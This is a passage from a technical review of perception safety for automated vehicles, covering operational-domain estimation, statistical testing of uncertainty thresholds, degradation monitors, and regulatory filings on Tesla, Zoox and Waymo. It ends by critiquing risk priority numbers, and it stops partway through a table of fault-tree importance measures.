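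These results show that the method can recover the region its records came from. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the region is safe. If the shuttle has often driven in fog and nobody has marked those drives as unacceptable, its ODD will include fog, no matter how many pedestrians the detector missed. The ODD will also leave out any safe condition the shuttle has never driven in. Step 5 helps only near excluded records that somebody has supplied.

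The method also needs more care as attributes are added. On an artificial ODD with five attributes, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly included 86% of the points outside the ODD. Calibrating the threshold as in step 6 largely solved this, but the calibration only limits how many valid conditions the ODD leaves out. Christensen and colleagues have not tested the method on wrongly labelled records or on conditions that change after the recording. They recommend it as a supplement to expert knowledge, which seems right. For the shuttle, its most useful output might be a list of conditions that the experts included but the shuttle has never encountered.

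### Does a threshold chosen in clear weather work in rain?

Neither experts' ranges nor dense records show how well a detector performs in a particular condition. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, propose testing whether a detector that meets a performance target in one condition still meets it in another.

The detector detects cars in lidar data. It consists of four copies of a network called PointPillars, trained from different random starting points, and reports a car only if at least three copies find it. It has two measures of uncertainty. The spatial measure rises as the copies' boxes overlap less, and the existence measure rises as their confidence that a car is present falls. The system rejects every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so the planner never receives it.

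The target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong. Patel and Jung calculate this share for each frame and then average over frames. A frame with four accepted detections, one of them wrong, counts as 25%, and a frame with no accepted detections counts as zero. The average must not exceed a limit $a$.

A statistical procedure called Learn then Test chooses the threshold. It starts with the strictest candidate and moves towards more lenient ones, checking each time whether the data give convincing evidence that the share of errors is within the limit. It stops at the first candidate that fails and keeps the one before it. The chosen threshold meets the limit with a probability of at least 95%, but this guarantee covers only data like those used to choose it, with the same mix of distances, weather and places.

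Next, Patel and Jung apply the same threshold to a separate dataset from another condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong outputs. The outcome depends on where this interval lies relative to the limit. The example intervals are for a limit of 10%.

| Outcome | Rule | Example interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | The whole interval is at or below the limit | 4% to 8% | Use the threshold, if enough real cars still reach the planner |
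| Not applicable | The whole interval is above the limit | 12% to 20% | Choose another threshold, restrict the ODD, or add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle |
| Not determined | The limit lies inside the interval | 6% to 15% | Record more data, and treat the condition as unverified until then |

If even the strictest candidate threshold fails in the first condition, the developers have no threshold to transfer. They must then collect more data in that condition or ask for a different limit.

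Treating "not determined" as a separate outcome is the most useful part of the design. In an ordinary report, an average of 9% in rain might count as meeting the 10% limit, even if the data were too scarce to rule out 15%.

### What happened with distance, rain and another dataset

Patel and Jung compared near with far detections on KITTI and nuScenes, setting the boundary at about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes. On nuScenes, they also compared clear weather with rain. They then transferred thresholds between the datasets, each of which had its own trained detector. Before computing any outcome, they fixed three target limits (1%, 0.1% and 0.01%) and two looser limits for exploration (5% and 10%).

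The test was first run with every frame treated as independent evidence, and it was repeated with five random divisions of the frames. The table shows the worse of the two uncertainty measures' results.

| Threshold transferred | At the 1% limit | At the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| From near to far | Not applicable in 1 of 5 divisions, on KITTI | Not applicable in at least 4 of 5 |
| From far to near | Not applicable in 3 of 5 divisions, on nuScenes | Applicable in all 5 |
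| From clear weather to rain | No "not applicable" outcome | Not applicable in at least 4 of 5 |
| From nuScenes to KITTI | Not applicable in all 5 divisions | Not applicable in all 5 |

At limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, the procedure could not select any threshold. The better result for rain at the 1% limit is not very reassuring either, because for the spatial measure, three of the five divisions produced no clear-weather threshold to transfer.

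The thresholds that did meet the 1% limit after a transfer accepted at most 29% of the cars the system had correctly detected. Thresholds chosen and used in the same condition did little better, accepting a median of at most 33%. A threshold can also meet the limit by accepting almost nothing, because empty frames count as zero. This happened with the spatial measure when Patel and Jung moved a threshold from KITTI to nuScenes.

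A shuttle that rejected every detection would score perfectly on this target but would hit pedestrians. Patel and Jung therefore want developers to report the share of correct detections that a threshold keeps, and to set a second target for missed objects. That share still overstates the detector's performance, because it leaves out cars that the four networks had already missed. On nuScenes, the detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars before any threshold was applied.

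Consecutive labelled frames in a 20-second nuScenes scene are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars, so they are far from independent. When the unit of evidence was a whole recorded sequence, such as one of these scenes, only 5 of the 240 outcomes were decisive, compared with 168 when it was a single frame. All five were "applicable" outcomes on nuScenes at the 10% limit. No transfer was found to be "not applicable", and the data could not show that the detector met the 1% limit anywhere.

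The failures in rain and at far distance are therefore strongly suggested but not statistically established. In a further check, Patel and Jung kept each sequence entirely in one part of the data but still counted frames. Every transfer that had failed in at least four of the five divisions failed again. This suggests that near-copies in both parts did not cause the failures, though it doesn't make the frames independent.

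The detectors were also not very strong. The nuScenes networks completed about half of their planned training, and the study covers one network design and one class of object. On KITTI, some of the detections counted as wrong may be real cars without a label, a common problem in that dataset. The percentages are weak evidence about a commercial lidar system, but a team could run the same test on one.

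### Why the usual separation score missed the rain problem

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than every correct one.

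With a threshold chosen for the 10% limit, the average wrong share per frame rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The AUROC of the existence measure also rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have concluded that the measure worked as well in rain as in clear weather.

The AUROC didn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the proportion of detections that are wrong. Before the system rejected any detections, 33% were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain. Suppose that in both conditions the threshold accepts 50% of the correct detections and 14% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 detections in clear weather, the system accepts 335 correct and 46 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. Out of 1,000 in rain, it accepts 290 correct and 59 wrong ones, so 17% are wrong.

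The acceptance rates are invented, but the two results match what Patel and Jung measured when they pooled all the frames. The average per frame rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. The rainy scenes came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only reason for the extra wrong detections.

The AUROC did reveal the problem at far distance, falling from 0.915 to 0.845 on KITTI and from 0.729 to 0.655 on nuScenes. But it was misleading between the datasets, rising from 0.749 on nuScenes to 0.905 on KITTI even though the transferred threshold failed on KITTI in every division. The KITTI networks agreed more closely with one another, so all their uncertainty values were lower, and a threshold that was strict on nuScenes was lenient on KITTI. It let through about 25% of the wrong detections, up from 8%.

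### How many recordings does a claim need?

A short calculation gives the minimum amount of data for a claim that a detector meets its limit. Take the most favourable case, in which $n$ independent recordings contain no errors at all. If the true probability of an error in a recording were equal to the limit $a$, the probability of such a clean result would be

$$(1-a)^n$$

The developers want this probability to be no greater than some small value $d$, the risk of wrongly declaring the limit met:

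$$(1-a)^n \le d$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-a)\le\ln d$. Since $\ln(1-a)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-a)}$$

For a limit of 1% and a risk of 5%, this is $-2.996/-0.01005$, or 298.1, so the developers need at least 299 clean recordings. For a limit of 10% and the same risk, they need at least 29.

Patel and Jung need two separate sets of recordings, one to choose the threshold and one to test it. The test set has to be larger because they allow a risk of only 2.5% in each direction.

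| Limit | Recordings to choose the threshold | Recordings to test it | Rain scenes available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 368 | 9 to 12 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 9 to 12 |

The validation part of nuScenes has 24 rainy daytime scenes, too few to confirm even the 10% limit. With 12 clean scenes in the test set, the developers could confirm a limit no lower than about 26%, and with 9, no lower than about 34%. Counting frames instead of scenes hides this shortage. One split had 392 rainy frames for choosing the threshold and 414 for testing it, which looks like enough to confirm the 1% limit.

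The formula gives a minimum, and a single recording with an error raises the requirement. The number of recordings grows in proportion to $1/a$, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many. Greater certainty requires a smaller increase. If a safety argument relied on ten such outcomes, the developers would have to divide the permitted risk by ten, but each test at the 1% limit would need only 597 recordings instead of 368. Showing that a detector fails to meet a limit can take much less data, because a few recordings full of errors may be enough.

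The main obstacle is collecting enough independent scenes. The 667 rainy scenes needed for the 1% limit would last less than four hours at 20 seconds each, but scenes from the same drive are not fully independent because they share the same shower, streets and vehicle. If the shuttle's team counted each rainy day as one independent scene and the campus had 120 rainy days a year, one shuttle would need about five and a half years. Using shuttles at several hospitals could shorten this and would add variety.

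Patel and Jung's bound applies to tests that assume nothing about how errors are distributed over the recordings. A team that could justify an assumption about that distribution, for example that errors vary little from one rainy day to another, might need fewer recordings. But it would need data from rainy days to support this assumption, and it lacks that data.

### Combining the conditions into one rate

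Regulators and managers often want a single figure for the whole ODD. If $r_c$ is the error rate in condition $c$ and $\pi_c$ is the share of driving in that condition, the overall rate is

$$r=\sum_c \pi_c\,r_c$$

Suppose the shuttle's detector has an error rate of 2% in clear weather and 12% in rain. If it rains during 10% of the test drives, the overall error rate is $0.9\times2\%+0.1\times12\%=3\%$. In a wet autumn with rain 40% of the time, the overall rate is 6%. With a limit of 4%, the same software would pass in the test drives and fail in the wet autumn.

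The overall rate can't be higher than the rate in the worst condition. A detector that meets the limit in every condition therefore meets it in any mix, as long as the conditions themselves stay the same. If the test drives had only drizzle and the autumn has downpours, the 12% for "rain" no longer applies. Patel and Jung also note that the formula doesn't work for distance with their measure, because a single frame can contain both near and far cars.

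A team that calculates a separate rate for each condition can record rare conditions more often than they occur. If half of the shuttle's recordings were in rain, the raw average would be 7%, which wouldn't match any real season. The team could still calculate the correct 3% by weighting the two rates by how often it rains, according to campus weather records, and it would have far more evidence about rain.

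*CUBICS* (2026) turns this idea into a method for updating estimates during operation. The method estimates the failure probability and its uncertainty separately for each situation, then combines these estimates according to how often each situation is likely to occur. It also accounts for uncertainty about which situation a recording shows. In a test with a YOLO detector on BDD100K, the separate estimates revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. So far, the method covers only one component at a time and classifies each outcome as either a failure or not.

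### Conditions that the test set leaves out

A weighted average includes only the conditions that someone has listed. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, gives two examples of how much a good test result can differ from performance in the rest of the operating domain.

One network that recognises stop signs has an operational design domain (ODD) that includes all weather. It missed 3.33% of the signs in a standard German test set, which had no examples labelled as snow. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the images, it missed 32.6%.

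The second is a network that marks the pixels of railway tracks and other objects in images taken from trains and trams. Sahu and Carlan checked the coverage of its test data by counting pairs of labels, such as "rail track" together with "vegetation", and found 712 of the 714 possible pairs. The labels they chose for this count were types of object and did not cover weather. The images showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather but no fog. Adding artificial fog lowered the score, which measures how well the predicted areas overlap the real ones, from 57.68% to 43.87%.

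The size of these drops is uncertain because the fog and snow were artificial, and synthetic fog has proved a poor guide to real fog. The gap in the railway data doesn't depend on the artificial weather, because the count of pairs left weather out. Sahu and Carlan add that a pair counts as covered if it has just one image, so even a covered pair may have too little data to support an error rate.

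They propose a way of looking for such gaps, based on a technique from software testing that deliberately searches for defects:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as the coverage of label pairs, and identify the kind of defect it could reveal.
2. Apply the measure, and collect new test data if the result falls short of the target.
3. Check whether the network performs worse on the new data. If it does, the data has revealed a weakness.
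4. Repeat the process with a different measure.

The process is limited by the measures a team chooses, and some of the resulting test cases may be unrealistic. In one experiment, researchers altered images to trigger patterns of activity inside the network that the test set had not triggered. The network then missed 98.33% of the stop signs, but a vehicle might never encounter images like these.

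A test set built this way also cannot provide an error rate for ordinary driving, because its makers chose the images to cause failures. The 32.6% applies to a set in which every image has snow, and the 3.33% applies to a set with no snow. If the shuttle's team adopted the process, it would need two test sets. One would contain the conditions on the campus in known proportions, to estimate how often the detector fails. The other would contain the hardest cases the team could find, to show where the ODD needs to be smaller.

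## Can a system notice that it has left its safe conditions?

A smaller ODD protects pedestrians only if the shuttle stays inside it. Fog can drift across the campus during a trip, and the shuttle then has to detect that it can no longer see far enough. Engineers call this function degradation detection. It should lead to a minimal risk condition, which is the safe state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue, usually a controlled stop.

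A safe ending depends on a chain of four links. The condition occurs, the system recognises it, the system decides to act, and the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition or hands over to a driver in time. Once the fog has arrived, the probability that the rest of the chain holds is

$$P=P(\text{recognise})\times P(\text{act}\mid\text{recognise})\times P(\text{finish in time}\mid\text{act})$$

Suppose the shuttle recognises fog 99% of the time, decides to stop in 80% of those cases, and stops in time in 99% of the cases where it decides to stop. Overall, it stops in time in about 78% of its encounters with fog. A perfect fog detector would raise that to only 79%, whereas a perfect decision rule would raise it to 98%.

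The vehicle also keeps moving while all this happens. If it travels at speed $v$ and brakes at $a$, the distance it covers between meeting the condition and standing still is

$$d=v\,(t_{\text{recognise}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{respond}})+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In a car travelling at 90 km/h, the software might take one second to recognise the fog and half a second to issue an alert, and the driver might take another 2.5 seconds to look up and start braking. If the car then brakes at 5 m/s², it travels about 163 metres in total before stopping. The shuttle brakes itself, so with the same software delays it would stop within 10 metres.

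### What each monitor can miss

Sensor self-checks, such as tests for missing messages and frozen images, examine one sensor at a time. They can detect a dead lidar but not one whose mount has shifted, and they raise no alarm when a clean, working camera films a flooded road.

Comparing sensors reveals some failures that self-checks miss. In the earlier fog example, two channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog. If these channels are the shuttle's camera and lidar, exactly one of them misses the pedestrian in about 0.02% of encounters in clear weather and 18% in fog. A monitor that counted disagreements over the last 20 pedestrians would find at least one with a probability of 0.4% in clear weather and 98% in fog. It can therefore detect fog, although it cannot detect the 1% of pedestrians whom both channels miss in fog. It also needs objects to compare,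 so it gives no warning on an empty road before the first pedestrian appears. Ghost detections would add disagreements in clear weather.

Antonante and colleagues tested monitors that compare the outputs of different parts of a perception system, including its camera and lidar detectors. They ran the monitors on Apollo in a driving simulator with realistic failures. The monitors found faults more reliably than the simpler methods in the comparison and added very little computing time. These results are encouraging, but a simulator includes only the failures that people build into it, and it is a poor guide to how often a monitor would raise false alarms on real roads.

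Another kind of monitor checks whether the incoming data resembles the training data. A common version uses the list of numbers, or features, that a network calculates from each image. Developers work out the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of these features over the training images. For a new image with features $f$, the monitor then calculates the distance

$$D=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

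and raises an alarm if $D$ is too large. The covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training images hardly varied.

However, this monitor detects unfamiliarity, which is different from danger. A new mural on the hospital wall might trigger it without affecting the shuttle's ability to find people. Dusk might not trigger it, even if the detector performs badly then, because the training data contained plenty of dusk images. The monitor may also miss a wheelchair user far down the road, who fills so few pixels that the features of the whole image barely change.

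Uncertainty estimates come closer to measuring whether the detector is likely to be wrong. But even a threshold set with a statistical guarantee may fail in new conditions. The estimates are also usually computed only for detected objects, so a pedestrian the network misses completely has no uncertainty value. Using several networks doesn't necessarily help. In the NIST test, all five models missed the same stop sign.

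Weather data from outside the vehicle does not rely on the perception system's lenses or network. It allows the shuttle to stay in the depot when fog is forecast, which is safer than stopping halfway through a trip. But a forecast for the whole city can miss a fog bank beside the hospital's pond, and a weather service has no reason to report smoke from a burning car or water from a broken main.

False alarms limit all these monitors. Suppose that conditions are too poor for the shuttle 1% of the time, and that a monitor raises an alarm in 95% of poor conditions and 2% of good ones. The share of alarms that are genuine is

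$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.02}\approx0.32$$

Two out of three stops would be unnecessary, so the operator would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. It would then detect less of the fog.

### Stopping and handing over

On a quiet campus road, the shuttle can stop in its lane. A car that stopped in its lane on a freeway could be hit from behind, so it has to find a safer place using the perception that has just degraded. The place it chooses may also be unsafe. AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, reports a passenger's account of a Waymo taxi that tried to pull over for safety and got stuck in a flooded church parking lot.

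Driverless fleets also have people who can assist a vehicle remotely. These assistants usually depend on the vehicle's own cameras and data connection, so smoke that blocks the vehicle's view may block theirs too.

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the fallback, so the alert has to come early enough for the driver to look at the road, understand what is wrong and brake. A system can recognise fog correctly and still fail if it gives the driver one second instead of three.

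### Which link broke

Two kinds of official US filings show how these chains fail in real traffic. In a recall report, a company describes a defect for which it has decided to issue a recall. In an investigation, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, examines an alleged defect that it may or may not confirm.

| Case | Link that broke | Whose account | Latest position |
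|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla in glare, fog and dust | Recognition, or a warning too late for the driver | NHTSA's allegation, with observations from crashes | Engineering analysis under way in July 2026; Tesla's answers due on 12 August |
| Zoox in heavy smoke | Recognition | Zoox's recall report | New software released to all affected vehicles in use on 15 July 2026 |
| Waymo in floods | Decision | Waymo's recall report | Operating limits since April 2026; final remedy in development in May |
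| Waymo in closed freeway lanes | Recognition, decision or both | Waymo's recall reports and California's regulator | Driverless freeway trips halted; remedy in development in late November 2026 |

### Tesla: late warnings or none

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. It relies on cameras alone, a choice whose merits are disputed. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system to warn drivers when the cameras' view became too poor.

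NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. Its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

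The degradation detection system allegedly fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately, though NHTSA had not concluded that this was a safety defect. NHTSA observed that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

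Their shared dependence on the cameras could explain why the detector and the monitor failed together. Glare that hides the car ahead may also spoil the evidence the monitor needs. The monitor probably has its own dataset problems. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the monitor, which suggests that it is itself a learned model.

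Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This implies that it would have made no difference in the other six.

Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. That may be possible if the image sensor still records usable data around the sun. It seems less likely that any camera technique could do the same in dense fog.

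On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Among other things, NHTSA asked for the maximum distance at which FSD can detect an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the distance at which it can classify one. Where the severity of a condition varies, Tesla must state it in measurable terms, such as visibility range. The answers would approximate an operating boundary for FSD in metres, which could be compared with the vehicle's stopping distance.

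NHTSA also asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how long FSD then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. At 90 km/h, a car travels 25 metres every second. Another question is which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

In 2024, Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections. The answers could help show whether Tesla traded safety for comfort, but the questions alone are not evidence that it did.

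Tesla's public statements have been much more confident than its warnings to drivers. Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether this claim matches what the system can do in tests and on the road. It also notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. By then the investigation covered more than 3.2 million vehicles, according to the CarComplaints article.

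### Zoox: smoke at a fire

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Nobody had put out cones. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote Zoox employee, and the firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* to NHTSA (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. The recall covers 105 vehicles. The hard braking suggests that the vehicle detected a danger, but only after it had entered the scene. By then, stopping was no longer a good minimal risk condition, because a stationary robotaxi can get in the way of a fire engine.

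Having sensors besides cameras, as Zoox's vehicles do, doesn't guarantee that a vehicle will recognise smoke. Smoke impairs most lidars too, and if a radar detects a clear lane behind the smoke, its readings will look normal. A system needs to recognise the smoke itself, or the fire engines around it, to determine that it should keep away.

Zoox says that it reviewed its data and found no similar events, and that no one was injured in this one. That is reassuring unless the review relied on the same software to find smoke, in which case it could have missed other encounters. Before releasing the new software, Zoox had strengthened its procedures for avoiding active fires, a sensible precaution because it doesn't require the vehicle to recognise smoke.

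### Waymo: a flood that the car detected

In a different kind of failure, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and still drove into it. This happened on 20 April 2026, on a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles.

Better recognition might have made the car more certain, but it had already recognised enough to slow down. The rule for acting on an uncertain detection was the weak point. Let $p$ be the probability that the water is too deep, $c_f$ the cost of driving into deep water, and $c_s$ the cost of stopping for a harmless puddle. Stopping is the better choice when

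$$p\,c_f>(1-p)\,c_s\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c_s}{c_s+c_f}$$

If driving into deep water is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop as soon as $p$ exceeds 1%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road because of the traffic behind. If that reduced the ratio to 9, the car should stop only when $p$ exceeds 10%. This is only one possible reason why the defect concerned faster roads, since Waymo didn't explain in its report why the car kept going. Slowing down does little to protect a car from deep water, though it helps in fog.

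Waymo shrank the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company had identified room for improvement on flooded, higher-speed roads (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026). The company also pointed to its half a million trips a week. In a letter, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

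The limits depended partly on knowing about a flood in advance, but during a storm in Atlanta in May, another empty Waymo got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory. Waymo's other internal triggers had not taken effect either, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Waymo told AJC that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring and that the storm had been unusually sudden. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. No weather alert would cover those, so the car would have to recognise the water and stop.

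### Waymo: closed freeway lanes

Waymo made several rounds of fixes to address its difficulties on freeways. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction zones.

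In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributes the problem to failing to recognise the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. This wording leaves open which failure occurred each time. A car can detect every cone correctly without recognising that together they close a lane. It can also recognise the closure and enter the lane anyway to avoid something it rates as more dangerous.

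The June remedy addressed both possibilities. New software improved recognition and gave construction zones more weight. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in one, which limits the harm if recognition comes late. Waymo added more remote assistance and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

Waymo vehicles kept entering closed lanes, and the company counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways. It called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the entries had recurred despite corrective actions after May (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

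Waymo replied that the recent encounters on that freeway had caused no injuries or collisions. It said it was working with the state to resume service and would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed a new recall, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that the remedy was still in development.

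Removing freeways from the ODD is a blunt measure, but it is the most dependable one in these cases. The software can tell from a map whether it is about to enter a freeway, long before it has to interpret a row of cones in the dark. The June software had to recognise the closure at the scene, which was the step in the chain that had already failed.

### Why the filings cannot give failure rates

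Dividing the nine Tesla crashes by the number of cars would not mean much, and neither would comparing them with Waymo's collision-free freeway incidents.

The size of a recall is the number of vehicles with the software, not the number of failures. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles after one event, and Waymo's flood report describes one event for a recall of 3,791 vehicles. Both reports estimate that 100% of the vehicles have the defect, because they all ran the affected software or operated under the affected rules. That estimate doesn't mean every vehicle would drive into smoke or water.

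The number of failures is uncertain as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some crashes may therefore be missing. The July questions define a relevant crash as one in which FSD was engaged at any point from 15 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. If FSD fails to detect fog but the driver brakes in time to avoid a crash, the event doesn't meet this definition.

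Calculating a crash rate also requires a measure of exposure. Nine crashes in one million kilometres of driving in poor visibility would be one every 111,000 kilometres, while nine in 100 million would be one every 11 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather, so even a complete answer would give crashes per kilometre driven but not the rate in fog.

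Waymo's incidents aren't independent either. The 13 construction-zone incidents in its June recall happened on three days, with seven on one day in the Bay Area. The vehicles in those seven ran identical software and encountered much the same cones, so the incidents are closer to one failure repeated than to seven separate pieces of evidence. Comparing the 13 incidents with the 11 in the autumn wouldn't show whether the June update had helped, because Waymo had more vehicles by then and had added Austin to its freeway service, and the filings don't include how many closed lanes its vehicles passed correctly.

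Those correct responses are the data most needed to estimate a failure rate. To estimate how often a car recognises fog, an operator has to know about all the fog it drove through, including the fog its monitor missed, which the monitor's log doesn't record. The operator would have to find those drives another way, for example by matching routes with records from roadside weather stations or by paying people to review a random sample of recordings.

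## Which failure points matter most for safety?

Most missed objects do no harm, so engineers could not tell what to fix first even from a complete log of misses. Detection scores usually count a pedestrian missed at 60 metres the same as one missed at 6 metres, and they ignore the vehicle's speed and how long the miss lasts.

A short calculation takes all three into account. Suppose a vehicle travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance $d_{\text{stop}}$ to stop, including its reaction time, and a pedestrian is in its path at distance $d$. The perception system can miss that person for

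$$t_{\text{spare}}=\frac{d-d_{\text{stop}}}{v}$$

before it is too late to brake. The hospital shuttle needs about 7.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. With the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, it has 4.5 seconds to spare, or 45 frames at ten frames per second. A car at 90 km/h needs about 88 metres, so with a pedestrian 100 metres ahead it has half a second, or five frames. At 80 metres, even a perfect detector would be too late.

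Suppose a low sun makes the shuttle lose distant pedestrians for 0.3 seconds at a time, 1,000 times a year. This causes 3,000 missed frames and probably no collisions. Suppose the shuttle also misses five wheelchair users a year, each for the whole six seconds it takes to cover the 30 metres. This causes only 300 missed frames, but potentially five collisions. Ranked by missed frames, the low-sun failure would score ten times higher than the wheelchair failure.

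### Risk priority numbers

Many teams rank failure points by the risk priority number, the product of the ratings for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. The wheelchair row in the shuttle's data analysis scored 480. According to *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* (2021), the rating tables differ between companies, projects and products. A score of 480 may therefore mean different things from different suppliers.

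The ratings are ranks, which give an order but not the size of the steps between them. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report, explains that without well-defined steps, there is no formal justification for multiplying ranks or for claims such as "twice the risk". In the wheelchair row, better recordings lowered the occurrence rating from 6 to 3, which halved the product. If each step on that scale stood for a tenfold change in frequency, the failure would have become a thousand times rarer.

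Very different failures can also get similar numbers. If the team rated needless stops on an empty road 6 for severity, 9 for occurrence and 9 for detection, the product would be 486, slightly above the number for hitting a wheelchair user. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a paper on IT security, shows that with a typical rating scheme, one scenario can have almost a thousand times the actual risk of another with the same product.

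*Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) defends using the number to guide priorities, but not to measure risk. According to the radiotherapy report, it is unreliable for setting priorities too, because multiplying the ratings can give too much weight to middling ones.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) raises a further objection, questioning whether a hazard is less severe just because someone can detect it. Detection does reduce the risk if the vehicle responds in time, for example by stopping when its lidar fails. But Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the flood and still drove into it, and a favourable detection rating would have given that failure a lower priority.

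ISO 26262 ranks hazardous events by severity (S), exposure to the situation (E) and controllability (C), then adds the ranks. *Problems with Risk Matrices* describes these scales as logarithmic, so adding ranks roughly corresponds to multiplying the quantities behind them. Events with a sum of 10 get the strictest safety integrity level, D, and those with a sum of 7 get the lowest, A. Events with lower sums are rated QM (quality management) and need no special safety measures under the standard.

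A component rated QM can still cause harm. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe a hands-off driving function that switches on outside its ODD because perception has misjudged the conditions. They rate this event QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both at level 2. At those levels, an event can be rated QM only if exposure is in one of the two lowest classes, so the rating depends on the situation being rare. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high but don't measure it, so their example supports checking the component without establishing how dangerous it is.

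### Importance measures in the fog example

Once a fault tree has probabilities, engineers can calculate how much each basic event matters. Birnbaum importance is the difference an event makes to the probability of the top event:

$$I_B(i)=P(\text{top}\mid i\text{ occurs})-P(\text{top}\mid i\text{ does not occur})$$

It doesn't depend on how likely event $i$ is. Fussell-Vesely importance does, because it measures the share of the top event's probability that involves $i$:

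$$I_{FV}(i)=\frac{P(\text{at least one cut set containing }i\text{ occurs})}{P(\text{top})}$$

In the earlier two-channel fog example, the top event is both channels missing the same pedestrian, which happens in about 1 in 10,000 encounters. The table applies both measures to three events. The channels are identical, so the values for one channel also apply to the other.

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely |
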